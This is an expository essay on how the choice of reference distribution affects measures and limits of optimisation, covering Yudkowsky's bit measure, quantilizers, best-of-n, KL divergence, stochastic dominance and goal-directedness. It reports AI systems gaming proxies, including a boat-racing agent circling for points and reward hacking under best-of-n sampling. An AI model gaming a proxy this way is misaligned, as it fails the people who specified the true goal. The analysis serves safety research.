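# How the choice of reference distribution shapes measures of how hard an agent optimises

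## Measuring optimisation by rank against a reference distribution

An agent, as economists and AI researchers use the word, is anything that selects among actions, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Several researchers have tried to measure how far an agent pushes the world toward what it prefers. A common approach compares the agent's result with a probability distribution that represents no optimisation, or some ordinary amount of it. If a result at least that good would have been very unlikely under the distribution, the agent has optimised hard. The term "reference distribution" covers what authors variously call the base, the default or the prior. The same distribution can also be used to restrain an agent, by keeping its behaviour close to what is likely under the distribution. Both the measurement and the restraint depend on which reference distribution is chosen, and there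 are at least five serious candidates.

### Preferences, policies and proxies

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best but does not show how much better one outcome is than another. An agent therefore cannot use the ranking alone to choose between getting the second-best outcome for sure and tossing a coin between the best and the worst. A utility function supplies the missing information by assigning a number to each outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of some such function. The theorem does not fix the function's zero point or unit, so utilities of 0, 1 and 2 express the same preferences as 5, 25 and 45. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, conclude that any measure of optimisation that changes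 with the zero or the unit is suspect.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and runs toward it with probability 0.8, which fully specifies the mouse's policy in this simple setting.

Designers of AI systems rarely manage to write down everything they want, so they give the agent a proxy utility, a score that stands in for the true utility. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and maximised its score by driving in a small circle over a single boost, never finishing the race. Carey writes the true utility of an action as the proxy utility plus an unstated remainder. When the remainder is negative,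 its size is the action's hidden cost, the amount by which the proxy overstates the action's true utility.

### Yudkowsky's measure

The best-known way to score optimisation against a reference comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its simplest form, the method needs only a preference ordering and a finite list of possible outcomes. It measures the relative size of the target the agent hit as the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. This fraction is extremely small for real achievements (one would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's), so Yudkowsky takes minus its base-2 logarithm and gives the score in bits. Each additional bit means the target is half as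 large. An agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes has hit a target of two in eight and scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, while an agent that gets the best outcome scores 3 bits.

Counting fails when there are infinitely many outcomes, and it treats all outcomes alike even when some are far more likely than others. The general form therefore replaces the count with a probability:

rank measure of x = −log₂ P(a result at least as good as x),

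where P is the reference distribution. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel recommend this form even for finite lists, because it has a plain meaning. Two bits now means that the reference gave a one-in-four chance of doing as well as the agent did. Equal probabilities bring back the counting form.

An agent's action often determines only the probabilities of outcomes. The action's score is then the average of the outcomes' scores, weighted by those probabilities. If the reference distribution has eight equally likely outcomes, the best scores 3 bits and the second-best scores 2, so an action with a 50% chance of each scores (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 bits.

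Yudkowsky interprets the number as the surprise of an observer who believed that no optimiser was present. One reader of the post objected that if every optimiser that might be present always reaches at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone produces anything so good only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is sound. The measure can be used to grade a result, but judging whether an agent produced it also requires comparing the result with what such an agent would probably have done. The score doesn't measure effort either. Another reader compared a climber on a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a whole range. The second looks more capable, but the two scores are equal if the two summits are equally improbable under random selection. Yudkowsky replied that the measure only adds up probability and does not describe how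 hard the terrain is for any particular search method.

The same post raises the problem of choosing a reference, though Yudkowsky treats it as a complication in human ideas of impressiveness. He remarks that people judging a solution give little credit for what seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee might never find it. They measure improbability from a base level of human intelligence, and measuring from a random process would give a much higher score. Switching between these baselines changes the reference distribution, which can move a score by many bits.

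### Five plans and three references

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Yudkowsky notes that one can rank plans by expected utility in the same way as outcomes. Suppose an agent chooses one of five plans, A to E, with proxy utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The uniform reference gives every plan the same probability. The human reference uses how often people would pick each plan, and the trained-model reference uses how often an AI model would pick each one before a further round of training.

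| Plan | Proxy utility | Uniform reference | Human reference | Trained-model reference | Bits, uniform | Bits, human | Bits, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| D | 3 | 0.20 | 0.049 | 0.35 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| E | 10 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 4.3 |

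Under the human reference, plan D and everything better have a total probability of 0.049 + 0.001 = 0.05, so D scores −log₂(0.05) = 4.3 bits. Plan E scores 2.3 bits under the uniform reference, 10.0 under the human one and 4.3 under the trained-model one, although the plan and its proxy utility are the same in all three cases. A report that an agent "achieved 4.3 bits" could therefore describe plan D against human behaviour or plan E against the trained model.

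Under each of these references, E outscores D, D outscores C, and so on down. If agents choose at random, however, changing the reference can reverse which of two agents scores higher, unless one stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as likely as the other to reach any given threshold.

An agent can score bits by luck. One that picks plans exactly as people do averages 0.88 bits against the human reference, because its rare draws of D and E score highly while a draw of A scores zero. An agent averages zero only if it always lands at the bottom, so one that does no better than the reference has a small positive average.

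The score also doesn't depend on the size of the utilities, so E would score the same if its utility were 3.1 or a million. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel regard this as a defect, since achieving a second-best outcome that nearly equals the best seems more impressive than achieving one that barely beats the worst. They tried replacing the share of probability with a share of expected utility, counted upward from the worst outcome. Under the uniform reference, E then scores 0.68 bits. But adding a sixth plan with utility −1,000 and probability zero raises E's score to 2.31 bits, although nothing that could happen has changed. They rejected the alternative because of this sensitivity to the worst outcome.

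### Quantilizers and best-of-n

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, used the reference distribution to limit optimisation rather than to measure it. A maximiser takes the plan with the highest proxy utility, even if that plan scores well only because the proxy is wrong. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, was announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It sorts the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q. When q = 1, it reproduces the reference distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only actions with some probability under the reference.

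Carey describes the procedure for a list of separate actions. It goes through the actions from best to worst, adding up their reference probabilities until the total reaches q. Each action above this cut-off gets its reference probability divided by q, the action at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, and the actions below it get none.

With q = 0.05 and the human reference, plan E uses 0.001 of the allowance and D uses the other 0.049. Dividing by 0.05 gives E a probability of 2% and D a probability of 98%. Under the uniform reference, E has probability 0.2, which is more than the allowance, so the quantilizer always picks E. Under the trained-model reference, E has probability 0.05, exactly the allowance, so the quantilizer again always picks E. The same q therefore produces either an agent that almost never chooses E or one that behaves exactly like a maximiser, depending on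 the reference. Raising q to 0.1 under the human reference lowers the probability of E to 1% and of D to 49%, and gives C the remaining 50%.

Best-of-n is a cruder but far more common way to do something similar. It draws n samples from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy utility. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as a widely used way to improve a language model's answers, as judged by a second model trained to predict reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact probabilities when no two different results have the same proxy utility. If F is the reference probability of a result no better than x, and G is that of a result strictly worse, then best-of-n returns x with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, the chance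 that all n samples are no better than x minus the chance that all are worse.

With n = 20 and the human reference, best-of-n returns E 2% of the time, D 62%, C 36%, and B very rarely. The chance of E is almost the same as for the quantilizer with q = 1/20. The probabilities of D and below differ between the two, because twenty draws often contain neither D nor E. Best-of-20 returns E 99% of the time under the uniform reference and 64% under the trained-model reference.

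### Likelihood ratio and KL divergence

The likelihood ratio measures how far an agent has moved from its reference on a given plan. It is the probability the agent gives the plan divided by the probability the reference gives it. A maximiser that always picks E has a ratio for E of 1/0.001 = 1,000 against the human reference, but only 5 against the uniform reference and 20 against the trained model. The human-reference quantilizer has a ratio of 20 for both E (0.02/0.001) and D (0.98/0.049). A quantilizer divides reference probabilities by q, so it can never multiply one by more than 1/q. Taylor's guarantee about hidden costs depends on this limit.

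KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, condenses the ratios into one number. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, taken over what the agent does:

KL(agent ‖ reference) = Σ P_agent(x) · log₂ [P_agent(x) / P_reference(x)].

For the human-reference quantilizer both logarithms equal log₂ 20, so the divergence is 4.3 bits. For the maximiser it is 10.0 bits, the same as the rank measure of E, and the two measures always agree for an agent that is certain to take the single best plan. For other agents they generally differ, because KL divergence measures departure from human behaviour in any direction, good or bad, while the rank measure depends on how high the agent's plans are in the preference ordering. An agent that always picks A, the worst plan, scores 0 on the rank measure but has a KL divergence of 1.3 bits, since people pick A only 40% of the time. An agent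 that copies people exactly has a divergence of 0 and a rank score of 0.88.

Many papers compute the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, in natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as n rises. In the five-plan example with n = 20 and the human reference, the formula gives 2.95 bits and the exact value is 2.64 bits. The bound is close when no single answer is likely to appear twice among the n samples. This is true for long texts but not for a choice among five plans.

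*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) proposes a related quantity, "rare-valid lift", as a general measure of intelligence. It considers a set of futures that are improbable under passive dynamics but still meet the standards of the domain (a sentence must make sense, a program must run). The lift is the amount by which the system raises the set's probability, divided by the set's passive probability. If E were the only such future and the human figures stood in for the passive ones, an agent certain to reach E would have a lift of 999. Adding one gives the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is again 10.0 bits. The validity test serves the same purpose as Yudkowsky's preference ordering, and the lift depends just as much on the baseline.

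### Yardstick or limit

A badly chosen reference distribution makes the measure of optimisation misleading, and if the reference is used to limit the agent, it also changes what the agent does. In the quantilizer example above, q = 0.05 does not restrain the agent at all when the reference is uniform.

Experiments with best-of-n show why one might want to limit optimisation. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports tests of three language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which a separate reward model chose among the sampled answers. As n grew, the reward model's score kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by this pattern, in which the true reward falls past some threshold while the proxy reward and the KL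 divergence from the reference keep rising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a single parameter, which it calls optimization pressure, both to measure optimisation and to limit it. Lowering it keeps the agent closer to a uniform distribution over a set of policies.

An improbable plan is not necessarily a bad one. The example leaves open whether E's utility of 10 is a real success or a fault in the score. If E exploits a fault, the human reference is useful because it makes E rare. But if E is an excellent idea that people seldom have, making it rare loses most of its value. A reference used to limit an agent must give harmful plans low probability, while one used to measure optimisation must provide a baseline that makes scores comparable, so the best reference for limiting may not be the best for measuring.

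A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a measure can reflect this only if the default distribution already accounts for the difference.

Five reference distributions recur in the literature. A uniform distribution gives every outcome, action or policy the same probability, as when MacDermott and colleagues compare an agent with a uniformly random policy. A simplicity-weighted distribution gives more probability to possibilities with shorter descriptions. A distribution based on the world without the agent gives the probability of each outcome if the agent had not acted, or had taken some default action. One based on human behaviour gives the probability that a person in the agent's position would take each action, which is MIRI's example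 for the quantilizer. The last uses the probabilities that an AI system gave to its own outputs before further training. Beirami and colleagues describe a small KL divergence from this earlier model as a sign that its abilities have survived.

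## When a change of reference reverses a comparison

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give a small example in which the ranking of two agents can reverse. There are three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. The steady agent always gets the middle outcome. The gambler tosses a fair coin and gets either the worst outcome or the best. The steady agent has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2.

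Under a uniform reference, the middle outcome or better has probability 2/3, so the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits, and the best scores 1.58. The steady agent gets 0.58 bits and the gambler averages 0.79. If the reference instead gives the worst outcome a probability of 7/8 and each of the others 1/16, the middle outcome scores 3 bits, because the probability of doing at least that well is 1/8, and the best scores 4. These scores equal the utilities exactly. The steady agent now gets 3 bits and the gambler averages 2.

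Under the uniform reference, moving from the worst outcome to the middle one adds 0.58 bits to the score, and moving from the middle to the best adds 1 bit. The gambler gives up a certain middle outcome for an even chance of the best or the worst. This raises the expected score whenever the second step adds more than the first, as it does here. Under the bottom-heavy reference, the first step adds 3 bits and the second only 1, so the gamble lowers the expected score.

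The five plans from the earlier example show the same reversal. Suppose one agent always picks plan D and another picks A or E by coin toss. The first agent scores higher under the uniform reference, at 1.32 bits to 1.16, but the second scores higher under the human reference, at 4.98 bits to 4.32, because people pick E only once in a thousand times.

### Stochastic dominance

Some comparisons hold under every choice of reference. One distribution first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every threshold, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that threshold, and for some threshold it gives a higher chance. The philosopher Christian Tarsney illustrates this with two lottery tickets on one toss of a fair coin. The heads ticket pays $1 on heads and nothing on tails, and the tails ticket pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads. The tails ticket pays less if the coin lands heads,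 but it still dominates, because both tickets give a one-half chance of at least $1 and only the tails ticket gives any chance of $2.

Almost everyone agrees that an agent should reject a dominated option. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that permits choosing one, including rivals of expected utility such as rank-dependent utility, which weights an outcome partly by its rank. But dominance leaves many pairs undecided. Neither the steady agent nor the gambler dominates, because the steady agent is more likely to reach the middle outcome and the gambler is more likely to reach the best.

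For a finite list of outcomes with no ties, dominance turns out to be exactly what a comparison needs if it is to hold under every reference that gives each outcome some probability. The derivation is short. Number the outcomes x₁ to xₙ from worst to best. Let Tₖ be the reference probability of xₖ or better, and let sₖ = −log₂ Tₖ be the score of xₖ in bits. The reference always does at least as well as the worst outcome, so T₁ = 1 and s₁ = 0. After that the scores rise. An agent that ends at xₖ has collected every step below it, so its expected score is a sum over steps:

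expected bits = Σ (sₖ − sₖ₋₁) × P(the agent gets xₖ or better), for k from 2 to n.

The difference between two agents' scores is a sum over the steps. Each term is the size of a step multiplied by how much more likely the first agent is than the second to reach it, which is negative if the first agent is less likely. If the first agent dominates, it is at least as likely as the second to reach every step. Since all the steps are positive, no term is then negative, and the first agent scores at least as many bits under any reference distribution.

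For the converse, suppose the first agent is less likely than the second to reach some outcome xₖ. Make the step up to xₖ enormous and the other steps tiny, and the second agent comes out ahead. It remains to check that some reference has those steps. Choose any increasing scores that start at zero, s₁ = 0 < s₂ < … < sₙ, and set

pₖ = 2^(−sₖ) − 2^(−sₖ₊₁) for every outcome below the best, and pₙ = 2^(−sₙ).

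These probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The chance of xₖ or better is 2^(−sₖ), as required. So the negative logarithm of the tail probability can be any increasing function that is zero at the worst outcome, and choosing a reference amounts to choosing a utility function.

Ordinary decision theory has a closely related result. Tarsney notes that, for a fixed ordering of payoffs, someone can prefer one option to another while satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions exactly when the other option does not dominate it. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) define dominance this way in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, as a higher or equal expectation for every increasing function. The derivation above adds only that the rank measure can reproduce all of those functions.

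A tiny chance of something excellent is enough to break dominance. An agent that always picks plan D looks far better than one that copies people, who pick D or E only 5% of the time. But it does not dominate the copier, because it never picks E and the copier does so once in a thousand tries. The comparison reverses under a reference that gives D a probability of 99.87%, E 0.1%, and each of the other plans 0.01%. Always picking D then scores 0.0004 bits, since nearly everything the reference produces is at least that good, and copying people scores 0.010 bits, nearly all of it from the rare draws of E. Nobody would propose a reference that almost always produces a plan people seldom choose. The theorem covers all references, and considering only plausible ones would settle more comparisons than dominance does.

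### Utility functions in disguise

Yudkowsky's measure is appealing partly because it starts from only a ranking of outcomes. But scoring the gambler requires averaging the bits for the worst and best outcomes, and that average depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The reference distribution determines this distance, because the ranking gives only the order of outcomes.

The shape of the reference therefore affects how the measure treats risk. Suppose the outcome is an amount of money, and the score is minus the logarithm of the reference probability of getting at least that much. With a uniform reference between zero and some maximum, the score rises more and more steeply towards the maximum, so the measure rewards gambling. With an exponential reference, each further dollar cuts that probability by the same proportion, so the score rises in a straight line and agents are ranked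 by their average winnings. A Pareto reference, often used for large fortunes, has a much heavier upper tail. It makes the score logarithmic, so each doubling of the money adds the same number of bits and the measure favours caution.

*Expected Utility without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1995) gives a similar equivalence in economics. It rescales a utility function to run from 0 to 1 and treats U(x) as the probability that a random benchmark is no better than x. The expected utility of a lottery is then the probability that the lottery does at least as well as an independent draw from the benchmark. In the three-outcome case, the benchmark gives the middle outcome with probability 3/4 and the best with probability 1/4. The steady agent matches or beats the benchmark with probability 3/4 and the gambler does so with probability 1/2, which is again a ratio of 3 to 2.

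The benchmark and the 7/8, 1/16, 1/16 reference express the same preferences but are different distributions, because the benchmark method uses the probability below a result and the reference method uses the logarithm of the probability above it. Both are hard to interpret. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the benchmark might represent what the agent could expect from opting out of the choice, an uncertain threshold the agent hopes to clear, or a fair result for someone in the agent's position. They find none of these completely convincing, but they do use the idea to explain risk aversion. In their account, a cautious person is one whose benchmark puts most of its probability on bad outcomes.

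John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has a third way of turning utilities into probabilities. In base 2, each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. An efficient code uses shorter strings for more probable outcomes, so an agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the average length of the string needed to describe what happens. For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64. The steady agent's result takes 1.64 bits to describe, and the gambler's takes 2.64 on average.

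Wentworth splits the average code length into the randomness of the result and the result's KL divergence from the model behind the code. Both agents have a divergence of 1.64 bits, and the gambler's extra bit comes from the coin toss. Wentworth's model describes a world the agent would like, so good outcomes are probable under it. They are usually improbable under a reference for the rank measure, which describes a world nobody has optimised.

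MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accept the equivalence but doubt that it yields a measure. The one-bit gap between the two agents is the one-unit gap in their expected utilities. Multiplying every utility by ten changes no preference but makes the gap ten bits. The choice of reference gives the rank measure the same freedom. A reference with probabilities of about 0.65, 0.10 and 0.25 gives the three outcomes 0, 1.5 and 2 bits. It ranks all gambles exactly as the 7/8 reference does but assigns half as many bits, so two researchers could agree on every comparison and still report scores that differ by a factor of two.

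### What copying the reference scores

The zero point is also odd, because an agent that only copies the reference scores above zero. Copying people scored 0.88 bits in the five-plan example, and copying a continuous reference scores 1.44 bits on average. The 1.44 figure is 1/ln 2, the average of −log₂ between 0 and 1, because the share of the reference above a random draw from it is uniformly distributed over that range. With discrete outcomes the average is always lower. It is 0.72 bits for three equally likely outcomes and 1.09 for eight.

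An agent that always lands at the median of a continuous reference scores exactly 1 bit, less than the 1.44 bits of an agent that only copies the reference. An agent that always gets the same result matches the copier only if that result is at the edge of the top 37%. Subtracting 1.44 from every score would set copying to zero and make single scores easier to read, but it would not remove any reversals, because both sides of a comparison would move by the same amount.

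### Six conditions and what they leave

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel next tried to work out what a good measure would look like by listing what it should satisfy. The measure takes a reference, the agent's distribution over outcomes and a utility function. Their list has six formal conditions:

- Small changes in any of the three inputs change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score alone.
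- Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it alone too.
- The score is zero when the agent's expected utility equals the reference's.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- An agent that randomises between two distributions gets the corresponding average of their scores.

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure be interesting and not weird. It should provide information that expected utility does not, and a terrible outcome that never happens should not make it useless.

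They proved that the first six leave almost nothing to discover. By the condition on randomising, the score of a distribution must be an average of scores attached to single outcomes. These outcome scores are therefore themselves a utility function. Since higher expected utility must mean a higher score, this function ranks all gambles as the original one does, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then allows the two to differ only in their zero and their unit. The fourth condition puts the zero at the reference's expected utility. So the measure has to be

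(the agent's expected utility − the reference's expected utility) ÷ some positive unit.

The unit might be, for instance, the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. It could also depend on the reference in some cleverer way. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel don't rule this out, but they consider the result fairly strong evidence against finding anything interesting of that kind.

A measure of this kind uses the reference only to set the zero and the unit, so changing the reference cannot reverse a comparison between two agents scored against the same one. The steady agent beats the gambler under every reference. The drawback is that somebody has to supply the utilities, including their sizes, and the measure then adds little to them.

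Yudkowsky's measure meets the two conditions on rescaling and the one on randomising, and fails the other three. The three-outcome case is MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's counterexample to the rule that higher expected utility means a higher score. The five plans illustrate the failure of continuity. Under the human reference, D scores 4.3 bits. If the utility of plan C rises gradually from 2 to 3, D's score stays the same until the two plans tie. C's probability of 0.20 is then added to the tail, and D's score drops to 2.0 bits.

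One reader questioned whether the conditions are desirable, using the example of someone who wants only income and can either take a menial job or rob a passer-by and get away with it. Under the fifth condition, the job scores higher if it pays more, although the robbery is surely harder to carry out. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found the objection reasonable and replied that one might want to credit only useful optimisation.

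Alex Altair, who works on the theory of optimisation, has a more basic objection. For Altair, optimisation is movement up an ordering, and utilities are needed only when an agent has to choose between gambles. On that view, an ordering can rank two distributions only when one dominates the other. The reversal need not be a fault of the ordering, because the mistake is to average bits in order to rank the remaining pairs. This seems to me the more consistent reading of what an ordering can do, but it leaves many pairs of agents unranked.

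### Garrabrant's alternative

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, suggested dropping the condition on randomising and keeping the other five. Garrabrant's measure starts from disturbance, which is how far an agent has shifted the probabilities of outcomes, whatever its goals. This can be measured with KL divergence, for example. The agent then gets credit for the smallest disturbance of the reference that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. If it shifted a lot of probability and gained little, it gets no credit for most of that shift. When the agent does worse than the reference, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the least divergence needed to move the agent's distribution to one as good as the reference.

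The steady agent has an expected utility of 3. Under the uniform reference, the smallest change that reaches 3 moves the probabilities from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, a divergence of 0.14 bits. The gambler's expected utility of 2 is below the reference's 2.33, so its score is slightly negative. The table gives the results for both references.

| Reference | Rank measure, steady | Rank measure, gambler | Garrabrant, steady | Garrabrant, gambler |
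|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| 7/8, 1/16, 1/16 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.44 | 0.56 |

The steady agent scores higher than the gambler under both references, and would under any other reference that gives each outcome some probability, because the score always rises with expected utility. The scores themselves still depend heavily on the reference, and the gambler changes from a slight failure under the first to a success under the second.

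Without the condition on randomising, an agent's score is no longer an average of scores for single outcomes. For example, an agent that gets the middle outcome half the time and copies the uniform reference the other half scores 0.03 bits, although the scores of its two parts average 0.07. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having entropy, the average information in a random source, without any notion of the information in one message.

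The direction of the divergence also matters. Their formula averages the logarithm over the reference distribution, so an agent certain to get the best outcome scores infinity. Averaging over the improved distribution instead would make that agent's score equal to its rank measure.

### Background uncertainty

All of these comparisons treat the agent's result in isolation. Tarsney argues that dominance decides far more cases once we count everything else the agent cares about and cannot affect. Suppose an option has an equal chance of saving two lives or causing one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. Neither option dominates the other. But someone who cares about the total good in the world is also unsure how much already exists, and the option's result adds to that unknown total.

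For any threshold, the gamble helps if it succeeds and the background falls short by up to two units, and it hurts if it fails and the background clears the threshold by less than one unit. The first range of background values is twice as wide as the second. So if the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over three units, the gamble raises the chance of reaching every threshold and therefore dominates doing nothing.

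Pomatto and colleagues proved more generally that whenever one gamble has a higher mean than another, there is some independent noise that makes the first dominate the second when added to both. For a finite set of gambles with different means, a single source of noise can put them all in order. The noise needs thick tails but need not be enormous. For a bet with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough to make taking the bet dominate refusing it.

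This reduces dependence on the reference, provided that payoffs add up and the reference covers the totals. In the example of the steady agent and the gambler, their utilities can be treated as amounts added to a background that lies within 500 units of its centre 95% of the time. If the background follows the Laplace distribution that Tarsney uses, which is bell-like but has a sharper peak, the steady agent now dominates, and no choice of reference for the totals can put the gambler ahead. But the margin almost disappears. When the reference is the background alone, the steady agent scores 1.461 bits and the gambler 1.455, and the background by itself accounts for 1.44 bits of each score.

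Adding noise also requires numerical payoffs, which the rank measure was supposed to do without, because an ordering of outcomes cannot be added to a background. The dominant agent is then always the one with the higher average on the chosen scale, so changing the scale could change which agent dominates. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under plausible background risk, no theory that respects dominance and takes the background into account can be averse to small gambles. Since every reference corresponds to an increasing utility function, the same restriction applies to the rank measure when it scores the total of payoff and background.

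A change of reference can still reverse the comparison when an option has a small chance of a large benefit. Tarsney considers an option that loses one life with probability 1/2 and saves two with some smaller probability. With the same background, it has a higher expected value than doing nothing once the chance of success passes 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing once that chance passes about 0.2523. If success would save 2,000 lives instead, the two thresholds are 0.00025 and about 0.0030. Between these two thresholds, a twelvefold range, the gamble has the higher expected value, but doing nothing still ranks higher under some references.

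The argument also requires the background to be independent of what the agent does and to be part of the result being scored. These conditions are much more natural for someone concerned with all the good in the world than for a program whose proxy utility is its score in a boat race, where there may be no background to add.

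## The view that all possibilities should count equally

If changing the reference can reverse a comparison, one way to avoid arguing about which reference to use is to give every possibility the same probability. This uniform reference requires only a list of possibilities, not a model of what people would do or what would have happened without the agent. Two researchers who start from the same list and ranking will get the same scores, and each score is a simple count.

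A uniform reference also favours no goal. It is the only distribution that stays the same however one swaps the possibilities around, so an agent that gets its favourite among n outcomes scores log₂ n bits, whichever outcome that is. Under the human reference in the five-plan example, an agent that gets its favourite plan scores 10 bits if that plan is E, but only 1.3 bits if it is A. The principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what one knows, also supports a uniform reference for someone who knows only the list of possibilities.

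### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues build a uniform baseline into a measure they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict its behaviour. To compute MEG for a utility function U, one first finds the most random policy that achieves each attainable level of expected utility. These policies predict how agents of every level of competence would pursue U, while assuming as little else as possible. One then picks the policy m that best predicts the agent's actual policy π, and compares its predictions with those of random choice:

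MEG(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( log m(action | what the agent observes) − log(1/number of available actions) ) ].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, E_π averages over what the agent does, and the logarithms are natural. The subtracted term is the log-probability of any action under uniformly random choice, so the baseline is uniform over actions, not outcomes. An agent that acts at random scores 0. The highest score is the sum of log(number of available actions) over all decisions, and an agent reaches it by always taking a uniquely best action.

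For the mouse that runs toward the cheese with probability 0.8, the best-fitting policy has the same probabilities as the mouse. It predicts the mouse's moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always runs toward the cheese scores 0.69. Rearranging the formula shows that MEG equals the KL divergence of the agent's behaviour from random behaviour, minus its divergence from the best-fitting policy, so the agent gets credit only for the part of its departure from randomness that the goal explains.

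Rescaling the utilities leaves MEG unchanged, even if the multiplier is negative, so an agent that minimises a utility function scores as high as one that maximises it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. In the five-plan example, this would make ordinary human behaviour negatively goal-directed. Random choice picks E a fifth of the time and averages a proxy utility of 3.2, while people, who hardly ever pick E, average 0.9. The policy that best predicts them is therefore one that avoids proxy utility, and they score 0.37 out of a possible 1.61 for avoiding it, even though they may not have thought of E.

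MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent has to walk from one top corner to the other without stepping onto the cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it one square closer to it. When they increased how often an optimal agent acted randomly, from 10% to 90% of the time, its MEG fell toward zero. In a second experiment, they kept the agent optimal but enlarged the goal from one square to four. MEG for the stated goal fell again, because more policies do well on an easy task and success is then weaker evidence of optimisation. But when they searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the stated one.

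*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a related measure that uses random performance only to set its zero point. It compares a model's performance on tasks that involve measuring and stacking blocks with what the model could achieve by fully using its own capabilities. Full use of those capabilities scores 1, so a model that measures blocks badly can build a poor tower and still score 1 if it did its best. The same model would score lower on MEG because its errors make its behaviour look more random.

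### A guarantee that depends on counting

Equal counting can also justify a limit on an agent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward can differ from the true reward. In one example, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, so the robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands there. The paper calls such a state corrupt. It measures performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the environment fully.

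If the corruption is unrestricted, no agent can do well. For every environment there is another with the same observed rewards in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the agent cannot tell the two apart. Even if only a few states are corrupt, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose nearly all the true reward it could have earned, because the state it prefers may be one of them. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can fail just as badly, since it also settles on a single preferred state.

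Everitt and colleagues' quantilising agent visits every state, picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Their guarantee for this agent rests on three assumptions:

- At most k of the N states are corrupt.
- The agent can travel from any state to any other, and can stay in any state it chooses.
- High rewards are common. For every level between 0 and 1, the fraction of states with a true reward below that level is no larger than the level itself, so at least half the states are worth 1/2 or more.

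At least (1 − δ)N states then pass the threshold, and at most k of them are corrupt. The agent therefore picks a corrupt state with probability at most k/((1 − δ)N), and otherwise gets a true reward of at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/N), which gives

average regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(k/N))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. If 4% are corrupt, the bound rises to 0.36. Everitt and colleagues concede that the assumption about staying put usually fails outside toy problems.

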